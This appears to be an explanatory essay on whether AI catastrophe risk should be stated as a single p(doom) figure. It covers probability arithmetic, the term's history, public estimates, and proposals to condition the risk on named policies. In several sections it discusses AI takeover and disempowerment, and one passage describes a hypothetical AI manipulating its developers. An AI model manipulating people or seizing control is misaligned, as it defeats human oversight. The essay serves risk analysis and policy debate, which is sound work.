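# Should AI risk be stated as a single probability of doom?

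## What p(doom) means and how people came to ask for it

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe for humanity. People mostly give it as a percentage, without conditions. The term began as slang on an internet forum, and researchers, chief executives, journalists and a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission have since given their own figures. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put his below 0.01% in 2024, while the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

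What counts as doom depends on the speaker. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two terms describe this loss of control. An AI takeover is when AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Disempowerment is when humans permanently lose control of their future while some or all of them survive. Many people who quote a p(doom) don't say which outcomes they include. The mathematician Timothy Gowers does, stating at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he means only extinction by AI.

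People who agree that AI risk is serious still disagree about whether a single number is a sensible way to state it. Part of the disagreement is about what kind of probability p(doom) is.

### Credences and frequencies

Some probabilities come from counting. If an insurer has records of 10,000 drivers of a certain age, and 300 of them crashed last year, the insurer can expect about 3% to crash next year, and anyone who doubts the figure can check the records. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophe, because it has never happened and the machines people worry about most do not exist yet.

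P(doom) is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that a person who gives 20% is not reporting that doom occurred in 20% of comparable cases. It also warns against taking "doom" to mean that catastrophe is inevitable, since the figure is only the probability that one happens.

A credence is a degree of belief, commonly defined by comparison with drawing a ball from an urn. Someone has a 20% credence in an event if they are exactly as confident that it will happen as they are of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 20 of the 100 balls are red. The more familiar test, asking what odds a person would bet at, works badly here because a winning bet on human extinction cannot pay out. Credences must also obey the same arithmetic as frequencies. The credence that an event will happen and the credence that it won't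 must add up to 1, and nobody can consistently give extinction by AI a higher probability than AI catastrophe of any kind, since extinction is one such catastrophe.

A person can have perfectly consistent credences and still be wrong about nearly everything. A further test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts, and a single p(doom) gives almost nothing to check. If humanity is still here in 2100, that is what both a person who said 10% and a person who said 0.1% expected, and if it isn't, nobody will be left to check. Evidence of calibration has to come from the same person's record on other questions, and it is unclear how far a good record on elections carries over to the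 end of the world. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave CNN a figure of 10% to 20% in August 2026 and in the same interview called such estimates a "wild guess" and a "gut feeling".

### Conditional and unconditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another thing happens. The notation is P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", and the definition is

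P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

which works as long as P(B) is not zero. An unconditional probability is plain P(A), with no "given" attached. The law of total probability connects the two. In words, the unconditional probability of an event is the average of its conditional probabilities, each weighted by how likely its condition is. In symbols, for one condition that either holds or does not,

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

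With more than two possibilities there is one term for each, provided that the list covers every case and no two cases overlap.

A commuter thinks there is a 30% chance of a rail strike tomorrow. If there is a strike, she has an 80% chance of being late for work, and if there isn't, she has a 10% chance. Her unconditional probability of being late is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31, or 31%.

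That 31% is a correct answer to her question, but it isn't her chance of being late on a strike day or on a normal day. A colleague who agrees with her about both kinds of day but thinks a strike is less likely (10%) gets 0.08 + 0.09 = 17%. They seem to disagree about how reliable the commute is, when they only disagree about how likely a strike is. Another colleague might put the chance of a strike at 60% and the chance of being late in a strike at only 45%, because he knows a good bus route. His sum is 0.27 + 0.04, which is also 31%, even though he thinks a strike is more likely and would delay him less often.

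The same arithmetic applies to AI. A conditional estimate might give the probability of catastrophe if the major powers sign a treaty limiting AI development, or if they don't. An unconditional estimate averages over both cases, and over everything else people might do, weighting each possibility by how likely the forecaster thinks it is. Most people who state a p(doom) don't explain how they reached it, but Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who put his own figure at around 20% in 2023, gave part of his calculation. He estimated a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. If the second figure is conditional on the first, as it presumably is, the product is a little over 25%, so some other input must have lowered the total.

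People also quote effect estimates, meaning how much a policy would change the probability of doom, other things being equal. Gowers uses one when he says that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is a tenth of a percentage point multiplied by the world's population of more than eight billion. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, so a person can calculate it without having a p(doom).

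### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in a May 2009 comment by Tim Tyler, a programmer, on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. In a 2010 comment, Tyler, who was not a doomsayer himself, argued that anyone who wanted to know the value of "p(DOOM)" should not ask an organisation that raises money by warning of doom. He meant the Singularity Institute, the non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He reasoned that people with extreme views of a risk are the most likely to found an organisation about it, that they attract others who think alike, and that fear brings in donations. Forum readers voted the 2010 comment down to a score of minus four.

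The next known written use came about a decade later, on 6 November 2021, in a long text conversation between Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. MIRI published it the next year as Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Yudkowsky had described a scenario in which an AI system, trained on games, text and puzzles, begins to manipulate the people around it. Shah replied that he could see this ending in catastrophe if the programmers ignored such an early warning sign, and added in brackets that the point was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning that a disagreement about p(doom) might depend on it. He considered this a side issue. He didn't define p(doom), and Yudkowsky responded to the point about the warning sign without asking what the term meant. That suggests people were already using the shorthand in conversation,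 though a forum user who searched for written uses between 2010 and 2021 found none.

Yudkowsky says that other people invented the term p(doom), and he dislikes it. Many people assume he coined it because he is one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk and has spent longer on the subject than almost anyone. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he complains that he had spent two decades telling people to stop swapping guesses at parties about when AI would arrive, only for them to start swapping p(doom) instead. The person who posted the thread had also believed that Yudkowsky more or less coined the concept, and posted it partly to correct the record.

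One reply there makes a subtler case against Yudkowsky, tracing the habit to his April 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", which discussed humanity's chances in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which going from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 67%). Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about fighting for changes in the log-odds and never gave an absolute number. The term itself predates the essay, since Shah's remark came five months earlier and Tyler's more than twelve years earlier. Whether the essay helped popularize the habit is harder to settle. The poster thought it did, but gave more weight to a general culture of attaching probabilities to things.

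The term spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, when Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public about AI. By December 2023 *The New York Times* was calling p(doom) Silicon Valley's grim new metric. By 2024 guests at Bay Area dinner parties were opening conversations with "What's your p(doom)?", and an Australian rock band had named its record label after the term. Guests on the podcast *Doom Debates* answer the question in a regular segment.

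A second wave came in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) was one of several reports that put the number in their headlines. A few weeks later, the economics columnist Tim Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) and asked why anyone faced with so many tangled considerations would not just make up a number.

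### Numbers people have stated

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several things the expression can mean, including the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and that we die soon after someone builds superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. The first two differ in their horizon, the date by which the event must happen to count. The third has a condition instead. Recent public estimates also vary in horizon and condition. In the table, "none" means that the remark, as reported, did not state one.

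| Source of the number | Number | Event | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None |
| Expert survey by MIT and the University of Queensland | 21.5% | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025 to 2030 | Business continues on its current path |
| Geoffrey Hinton, August 2026 | 10–20% | "p(doom)", not defined further | None | None |
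| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None |
| "15", pseudonymous developer of the speech tool 15.ai, September 2026 | Below 1% | Human extinction due to AI | 2100 | None; expects people to intervene |

The top two figures look close, but this means very little. Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes less severe than extinction, at any date, while the survey figure, which Scribner reports, is for one type of harm within about five years. Amodei's 25% also doesn't conflict with Hubinger's figure or with a much smaller chance of extinction.

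Hubinger and the developer of 15.ai really do disagree about the probability of extinction. Hubinger puts it above 10% by 2036, so he must also put it above 10% by 2100, because a longer horizon can't make the same event less likely. The developer puts it below 1% by 2100. Readers can tell that the two disagree only because both named an event and a date.

Estimates can differ just as much because of the conditions attached to them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, conditional on someone creating superintelligence. A person who agreed with him but put the chance of anyone creating it at 40%, and who ignored every other way AI could cause a disaster, would report an unconditional 20%, the top of Hinton's range.

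In June 2024 Hinton said that his own impression of the problem put the risk above 50%, but that he came down to 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of others. The higher figure is his inside view, which is what a person's own model of the problem implies before allowing for error or other people's opinions. The lower is his all-things-considered view, which includes those allowances. Either could be quoted as "Hinton's p(doom)". The figure he gave in August 2026 matches the lower one.

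Even a carefully stated time horizon can change when someone else repeats the estimate. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade", but a few lines later restates the estimate as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", which shortens the horizon from ten years to about four.

People have drawn different conclusions from all this:

- An unconditional number mixes a forecast with a plan, because the outcome depends on what people decide to do.
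- Forecasters should state the risk under named policies, for instance with a treaty and without one.
- Extinction, takeover and lesser harms need separate figures, each with its own date.
- A range or a full probability distribution is more honest than a single point.
- The uncertainty is Knightian, meaning that nobody can give a well-founded probability, so nobody should offer one.
- Trading numbers spoils discussion, because it draws attention away from the reasons behind them.
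- The single number is worth keeping, because it is a quick way to find out whether someone thinks the danger is remote or close to even odds.

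## The objection that one number mixes a forecast with a plan

Suppose a doctor tells a smoker that he has a 12% chance of getting lung cancer. If that estimate already factors in the chance that he will quit, the smoker can't do much with it. He needs to know his risk if he quits and his risk if he keeps smoking, because he decides whether to quit. Critics of p(doom) think humanity is in much the same position, and that anyone who asks for one number is treating a decision people still have to make as something to predict.

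Michael Nielsen makes this objection in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote as an imaginary interview. Nielsen is a scientist who worked on quantum computing, wrote a book about neural networks and took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015. He believes superintelligence could end humanity and that people should take the risk very seriously, but he has no strong view of how likely it is. When the interviewer asks for his probability of doom, he answers that the concept is "badly misleading" because the outcome depends on choices people can make. He thinks doom could be almost inevitable within decades or extremely unlikely, depending on those choices. Even without superintelligence, he thinks humanity could probably make doom almost inevitable with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. For him, the important task is to work out which choices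 lead to a good outcome and make them.

Nielsen calls p(doom) a "conceptual hazard", a concept that may lead people into mistakes merely because they use it. He grants that it works as marketing, because people may stop and ask why when a widely respected person states a high or low probability. But he dislikes concepts that are good for marketing and bad for understanding, because he expects shared misunderstanding to lead to shared mistakes.

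An outcome can have a probability even if it depends on people's choices. Elections do, and people forecast them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Nielsen that people sensibly ask whether their side will win a war, although the answer depends heavily on what they do. An unconditional estimate already allows for such choices, though whether a person can assign probabilities to their own choices is a harder question. The objection is stronger as a complaint that a single number loses information. Once the doctor has averaged the smoker's two risks into 12%, nobody can recover them from that figure.

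### The charge of fatalism

Nielsen says the term "p(doom)" began to frustrate him when he routinely heard people at AI companies use it fatalistically, ignoring that their own choices could change the outcome. They have more influence over it than most people, since they help decide how quickly to build more capable systems, how much to test them and whether to release them. When the head of an AI company states a p(doom), they are partly predicting what their own company will do.

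This is weak evidence. Nielsen names nobody and doesn't say how many people he heard, so the charge rests on one well-connected person's impression of conversations in 2023. Fatalism also doesn't follow from the number. A person can put the risk at 20% and believe that a treaty would cut it to 1%. To conclude that there is no point in acting, they would also have to believe that nothing people do makes much difference, and their p(doom) doesn't show whether they believe that.

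A percentage with no conditions attached looks like a measurement of something fixed, such as the half-life of an isotope, and a listener who isn't used to probabilities could easily take it that way. Predictions by powerful people can also do harm that the same predictions by outside observers don't. If the leaders of a company or a country announce that they don't expect their rivals to slow down, the rivals may reasonably conclude that those leaders don't intend to slow down either. Each side then has less reason to hold back, so the forecast helps to produce the race it predicted.

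Three years later, in *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argued against the wider belief that technology develops along a nearly inevitable path, sometimes even on a nearly inevitable schedule. He allowed that this could be true of simple, early inventions. But he argued that the number of possible technologies grows exponentially as inventions build on one another, so humanity will never develop most of them. Which ones it does develop depends on the ideas and institutions that guide research.

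He gives flying as an example of a risk that people have changed. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. Anyone in the 1970s who forecast the future danger of flying by studying only the aircraft of the day would have missed the main factor, which was how the industry would respond to accidents.

This shows that people can reduce a risk, but not that they will. Nielsen thinks aviation is a favourable case, because crashes are sudden and visible and airlines pay for them. He contrasts it with asbestos and cigarettes, where the harm took so long to appear that the market did little to prevent it. He expects many of the harms from superintelligence to be hard to see for a long time too. He still calls himself an optimist, and in both essays he warns of a "hubris" in pessimism, which is to assume that a problem has no solution because nobody can see one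 yet. Growing up, he thought nuclear Armageddon was likely, and he worried about the hole in the ozone layer, which countries largely dealt with through the Montreal Protocol.

### Four people and one policy

An invented example shows how much the total leaves out. Suppose AI companies will either race or slow down, with nothing in between. Ann thinks the two are equally likely. She puts the risk of doom at 35% if companies race and 5% if they slow down, so her p(doom) is

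0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% + 2.5% = 20%.

Ben also says 20%, but he thinks the risk is the same whatever the companies do. Perhaps he believes the danger depends on some fact about superintelligence that a few more years of work wouldn't change. Cal's estimates are three points higher than Ann's in both cases, and he is much more pessimistic about politics, giving slowing down only a 10% chance. Dee is nearly sure that companies will slow down and thinks it would be terrible if they didn't.

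| Person | Chance of slowing down | Risk if companies race | Risk if they slow down | Total p(doom) | Points removed by slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 35% | 5% | 20% | 30 |
| Ben | Any | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Cal | 10% | 38% | 8% | 35% | 30 |
| Dee | 95% | 62% | 2% | 5% | 60 |

The last column is each person's effect estimate, on the assumption that making companies slow down would change nothing else that matters. (In real cases that assumption can fail.)

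If Ann and Ben exchanged only their totals, they would think they agreed. Yet Ann should be willing to give up a lot for a slowdown, such as years of medical progress, while Ben has no reason to give up anything for one, at least to prevent doom. Ann and Cal, at 20% and 35%, would think they were far apart, although they agree that slowing down would lower the risk by 30 points. They differ mostly about what companies and governments are likely to do. If Cal became as hopeful as Ann about that, his total would drop to 23%.

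In general, if R is the risk when companies race, E is the number of points that slowing removes, and q is the chance that they slow down, then

p(doom) = R − q × E.

A listener who hears only the total on the left-hand side has one equation with three unknowns. Many combinations of values fit it, including some in which E is zero and some in which E is very large, so the total doesn't determine what a policy is worth.

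Dee has the lowest p(doom) of the four and the highest estimate of how much slowing down would reduce the risk. She already expects companies to slow down, so a guarantee that they will would lower her risk estimate by only three points, from 5% to 2%. If someone persuaded the companies to race, it would rise by 57 points, to 62%. For Cal, a guarantee would lower the risk by 27 points, and making a slowdown impossible would raise it by only three. Both think slowing down is hugely valuable, but Dee has most reason to defend the caution she expects, while Cal has most reason to campaign for caution he doesn't expect.

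The total can still be informative, despite the example. No policy can remove more risk than there is, so someone whose p(doom) is 0.1% can't consistently believe that a treaty would lower it by a percentage point. Anyone who wants them to support an expensive treaty will first have to persuade them that the danger is greater. A low total also limits what a person can believe about the separate cases. If Ann's total were 1%, and she still thought there was a 50% chance of a race, she could put the risk of doom in a race at 2% at most. A listener who knows roughly what someone expects companies to do can therefore learn a fair amount from their total.

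A change in someone's number is as hard to interpret as the number itself. If Cal's p(doom) falls from 35% to 20%, he may have decided that companies have a 60% chance of slowing down, with his views of the technology unchanged (0.4 × 38% + 0.6 × 8% = 20%). Or he may still give slowing down a 10% chance, but have read research and concluded that the risks are only 22% in a race and 2% otherwise (0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 2% = 20%). In the first case he expects companies to behave better, and in the second he has learned that the danger was smaller than he thought. Both things have happened with climate change. Countries have emitted less than they would have under business as usual, which reduced the risk of extreme warming, and scientists have narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which showed that the worst outcomes were less likely than they had feared.

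### Low numbers that rest on expected caution

Dee is a caricature, but some people do give a low p(doom) for similar reasons. They think rushing ahead would be extremely dangerous, and they expect humanity to notice this and slow down. Listeners are likely to take the low number to mean nearly the opposite, that the technology is fairly safe and nobody needs to slow down. If enough of them act on that belief, the caution that justified the low number may never happen. If Dee's estimate of the chance that humanity will be cautious fell from 95% to 50%, her p(doom) would rise from 5% to 32%, even though she had learned nothing new about AI.

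Even a questioner who knows the subject well can easily misjudge such people. The post *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends the number as a quick way to find out what to discuss with staff at the leading AI companies. It treats an answer below 1% as a sign that the person probably doesn't know the arguments, and an answer of 80% as a reason to go straight to what people in that job should be doing. Suppose Dee were more confident, giving caution a 99.5% chance and putting the risk at 0.2% with it and 62% without it. Her total would be about 0.5%. The questioner would then explain to her why AI is dangerous, when it would be more useful to ask why she is so sure that other people will be cautious.

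Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, reasoned similarly in June 2025. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, the host puts his own p(doom) at about 10% and asks for Pichai's. Pichai gives no figure. He says he is optimistic about p(doom), but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He reconciles the two by arguing that the risk has a "self-modulating" aspect, because if the danger really is high, all of humanity will at some point line up to prevent it. PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025) presented this as a theory of safety, although in the interview Pichai offers it more as an irony.

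If Pichai had answered with only a small percentage, listeners would not have learned that he considers the underlying risk "pretty high". His fuller answer lets them examine the prediction that a small percentage would depend on, that humanity will respond. He concedes that it is very hard to organise all of humanity in the way one can organise a company. The response would also have to come in time, and Nielsen gives some reason to doubt that it would, because defences against new threats often need coordination across a whole society, which is only as fast as its institutions, while superintelligence could speed up the discovery of the threats. Pichai is also forecasting his own conduct, since Google is one of the companies that would have to slow down.

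The philosopher Toby Ord was more explicit about the precautions his estimate assumes. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century, meaning human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, at about 1 in 6. This figure assumes that humanity will recognize such risks and take serious steps against them. Under business as usual, he thought the risk would be about twice as high, or 1 in 3.

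Those two figures allow a rough estimate of how much he was relying on a response. In a simplified model, the future holds either business as usual or a serious effort. Even if the effort removed the risk entirely, its probability would have to be one half to lower the average risk from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6. If the effort left a risk of 1 in 12, its probability would have to be two thirds.

Ord's figure for AI alone was about 1 in 10. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reproduces this figure and considers over several paragraphs which kinds of AI catastrophe it includes, but not how much caution it assumes.

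## The proposal to state the risk under named policies

Instead of a single p(doom), a forecaster can give a conditional estimate for each course of action people might take, which makes the assumptions about caution explicit. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has reason to prefer this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. If he thinks their choices matter that much, he needs at least two figures, but in September 2025 he gave a single estimate of 25% without tying it to any course of action.

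### Five levels of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gives a range of figures. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) considers five levels of political will and what people could do at each about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The less will there is, the less time and effort goes into safety.

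| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, while AI improves slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team in a company that gives it little support | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

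Plans C and D both aim at a "handoff", in which people pass the work of keeping AI safe to AI systems they have some reason to trust. Under Plan C, the company would do this quickly and perhaps clumsily. Under Plan D, the small team would get as much useful research as it could from the AI systems and prepare for a plausibly safe handoff. Greenblatt thinks that under Plan E people should mainly try to create more political will.

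He puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, a gap of 68 percentage points. (Whether a treaty would remove 68 points from a world with no appetite for one is a separate question, since the worlds that reach Plan A probably differ in other ways too.)

To get from these figures to a total, a person also needs the likelihood of each plan. Suppose someone accepts Greenblatt's two figures, thinks the risks under the other plans lie between them, and gives Plan A a 10% chance and Plan E a 20% chance. Her total must be at least

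0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 7% = 15% + 5.6% = 20.6%,

which is what she would get if Plans B, C and D were all as safe as Plan A. It can be at most

0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 75% = 0.7% + 67.5% = 68.2%,

which is what she would get if they were all as dangerous as Plan E. The range is wide because she gives the middle plans a 70% chance between them, and the extremes tell her little about those.

Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D even though Plan A is much safer, and an invented example shows why this can make sense. If a campaign raised the chance of Plan A by half a percentage point and lowered the chance of Plan E by the same amount, it would lower the total risk by 0.005 × 68, or 0.34 points, where 68 is the gap in percentage points between the risks under the two plans. If the same people could instead cut the risk under Plan D by two points, and Plan D had a 40% chance of happening,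 they would lower the total by 0.8 points. This comparison requires the likelihoods of the plans, so a forecaster who gives only the risk under each plan leaves out something people need when they choose what to work on.

Naming the policy helps people find out what they disagree about. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, reads Amodei as believing that the right choices within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland and colleagues think making it that small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. In Greenblatt's terms, Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much risk is left under something like Plan B.

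A named policy can be more complicated than "slow down" or "race". Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Anyone estimating the risk under this policy would still have to average over what China might do. The same is true of any policy that one country can adopt by itself, so conditional estimates reduce the mixing of forecasts and plans but don't eliminate it.

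### Christiano's coin flip

Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and previously headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In November 2026, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave two estimates of the risk of AI takeover, speaking for himself, not the board.

Christiano gave one such estimate in a lecture in Toronto on 9 November. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge, as humans are today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He hoped the real risk was lower, because governments might step in, but said it would be exceptionally high even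 then.

The other came a week later, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. Christiano said the world faced "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, may make this sound more precise than it was. He was choosing between orders of magnitude, and 7% or 15% would fit his words about as well.

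The 10% seems to be unconditional, since Christiano added that the risk would be "significantly more" if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. His other remarks suggest a full-speed estimate for the next year somewhere in the teens. A constant risk of about 21% a year adds up to about 50% over three years, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is about 0.5. He had said in Toronto that much of the risk lay further out, so the first year should be below 21%.

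A second check gives a similar answer. Christiano thought there was perhaps a one in three chance that companies would build superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down. According to Patel's summary, he also thought no single current approach had more than a 50% chance of letting people control it. If people failed to control it half the time, and it took over within the same year whenever they failed, the risk would be 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17%. This calculation is crude, since several approaches together might work better than any one of them, but the estimates seem consistent, which nobody could have checked from the 10% alone.

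The figure of 10% after one year averages over everything companies might do, while the figure of 50% after three years assumes they go as fast as possible. A reader who treats the two as points on one curve would conclude that the risk rises to about 25% a year in the second and third years, but part of that rise comes only from the change of condition.

Conditions also change as people repeat them. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) explained that the two figures covered different periods and that the larger one was conditional. But it gave the condition as AI companies failing to take "proactive steps", which is different from developing AI as rapidly as possible, since a company could race and still take many steps to make its systems safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, kept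 the condition about speed but left out the three-year period and described the outcome as things ending disastrously. Both writers were trying to report the estimate accurately, and both wrote within two weeks of the lecture.

Christiano's preferred policy is narrower than a general slowdown. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. Constantin reports that he told Patel this would take months at least, and possibly six to twelve. He worries that if companies built very powerful AI and then held it back for safety, an adversary could steal it and race ahead. On this view, the risk if companies slow down depends heavily on whether they have secured their systems first, so "if companies slow down" is too vague to be a useful condition.

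He had a similar problem in 2023, when he put the chance of takeover at 22% with the efforts people would realistically make, and at 50% if nobody made any policy effort to avoid it. He then corrected the comparison, because the 50% covered only takeover by AI systems that humans build, while the 22% also covered takeover by systems that AI builds later. His unconditional figure for human-built systems was 15%, so he thought people's likely efforts would remove about 35 percentage points of risk. If nobody made any effort for the indefinite future, he thought takeover might be 80% to 90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

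Christiano gave a 50% figure in both 2023 and 2026, but he now expects that risk much sooner and under a milder condition. The 2023 figure had no deadline and was for a world that made no effort to avoid takeover. The 2026 figure covers only three years and is for a world that develops AI as fast as possible, where companies may still be doing a good deal of safety work.

Christiano was never happy with "no effort" as a condition and doubted that it was fully coherent. Companies have commercial reasons to make AI systems do what customers want. A company that trains its product not to deceive people because deception is bad for sales may also be reducing the risk of takeover, and it is hard to say whether this counts as effort.

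The person Christiano was debating gave a figure of 95%, but that assumed that whatever precautions people tried would be insufficient. Almost anyone should give a high number on that condition, because it already assumes most of what a takeover requires. The number is therefore a poor measure of how hard someone thinks takeover would be to prevent. Christiano still thought the gap between their figures reflected a real disagreement, since he had very little idea how hard prevention would be and wasn't persuaded by the arguments that takeover was the strong default.

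### MIRI's claim without a number

MIRI states the risk as a conditional, without a percentage. It holds that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, the expected result is that everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, shortened this claim for the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who accept the claim can still have almost any p(doom), depending on how likely they think it is that anyone will build superintelligence that way.

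MIRI can argue for a halt without saying whether "expected" means 80% or 99%, because hardly anyone who believed either figure would want to go ahead. A precise figure would matter more to someone who thought the risk was around 3% and was weighing it against the diseases AI might cure, but that person rejects MIRI's claim altogether and doesn't need a more exact version of it.

The condition is easier to criticize, because the methods will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence, and much of the disagreement is about whether the new ones will be safe enough. A LessWrong commenter raised this problem about a similar question, which asked for the risk from building superintelligence soon with present techniques. The commenter expected the answer to overstate the actual risk, perhaps drastically, and predicted many frustrating conversations in which one person quoted the answer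 and another mistook it for the risk on the current path.

This objection was stronger when superintelligence seemed decades away. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace all the human researchers at an AI company, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. If they are right, there isn't much time for methods to change before the most dangerous period begins. But automated researchers could invent new methods much faster than people do.

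Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have described what a halt might involve. Under their proposed international agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. People could keep using current, safe AI applications. Because the countries don't trust each other, much of the proposal depends on verifying that each one complies.

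Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, both at MIRI, also compared four possible futures and preferred one called "Off Switch and Halt". According to the forum post *we need breadth first ai safety plans*, their report implies that this strategy is best because it depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways.

Counting the conditions each policy needs to succeed is a way to compare policies without giving probabilities, but it can be badly misleading. A plan that needs three independent things to go right, each with an 80% chance, works about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). A plan that needs only one thing to go right is much worse if that thing has a 10% chance. Critics of a halt mostly doubt that the United States and China would agree to one, and answering them requires an estimate of how likely an agreement is, which a count of conditions doesn't provide.

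### Asking for a policy instead of a probability

Yudkowsky complained in a thread about people swapping p(doom) estimates. He said they would learn more by instead asking each other what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

People could learn a lot about each other's views of the technology from the answers. Someone who thinks a small team could soon build superintelligence in secret with a handful of chips will have to name a drastic policy, such as worldwide surveillance of computing, while someone who thinks it will take enormous data centres can name a limit on those, since they are hard to hide. One forum user described a similar experience in an argument about free speech, which went nowhere until the user proposed specific rules for social media and found that they both agreed on them.

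Other forum users thought the question was badly put. One asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant, since a United Nations treaty, a rule from American regulators, and a change of mind among the top 20 people at each of the top 20 AI companies are very different things to hope for. The same critic asked why it had to be a single policy when, realistically, preventing extinction might take several measures that are each too weak alone. Looking for one sufficient policy could draw attention to dramatic actions for no good reason. The natural reply is that a package of measures is also a policy, so an answer can include as many as it needs.

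Asking for a "necessary and sufficient" policy also causes a logical problem. If a ban on large data centres and a ban on certain research would each be enough, then neither is necessary, because the other would work without it. The only strictly correct answer would be a long list of alternatives joined by "or". One user suggested asking instead for a minimal sufficient policy, meaning one that would work but would fail if any part were removed.

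A harder problem is deciding how much risk can remain under a policy that counts as preventing extinction. No policy brings the risk to zero, and someone who would accept 10% can name a much weaker policy than someone who insists on 1%. One participant remembered Yudkowsky saying several times that he would take any solution that brought the risk down to 50%. Another wanted AI to be no more dangerous than nuclear war. A third proposed asking for a policy that would make preventing extinction by AI no longer close to civilisation's top priority, but the risk from AI could fall a great deal and still be the largest problem. Each of these standards puts a probability, or at least a comparison of risks, back into the question.

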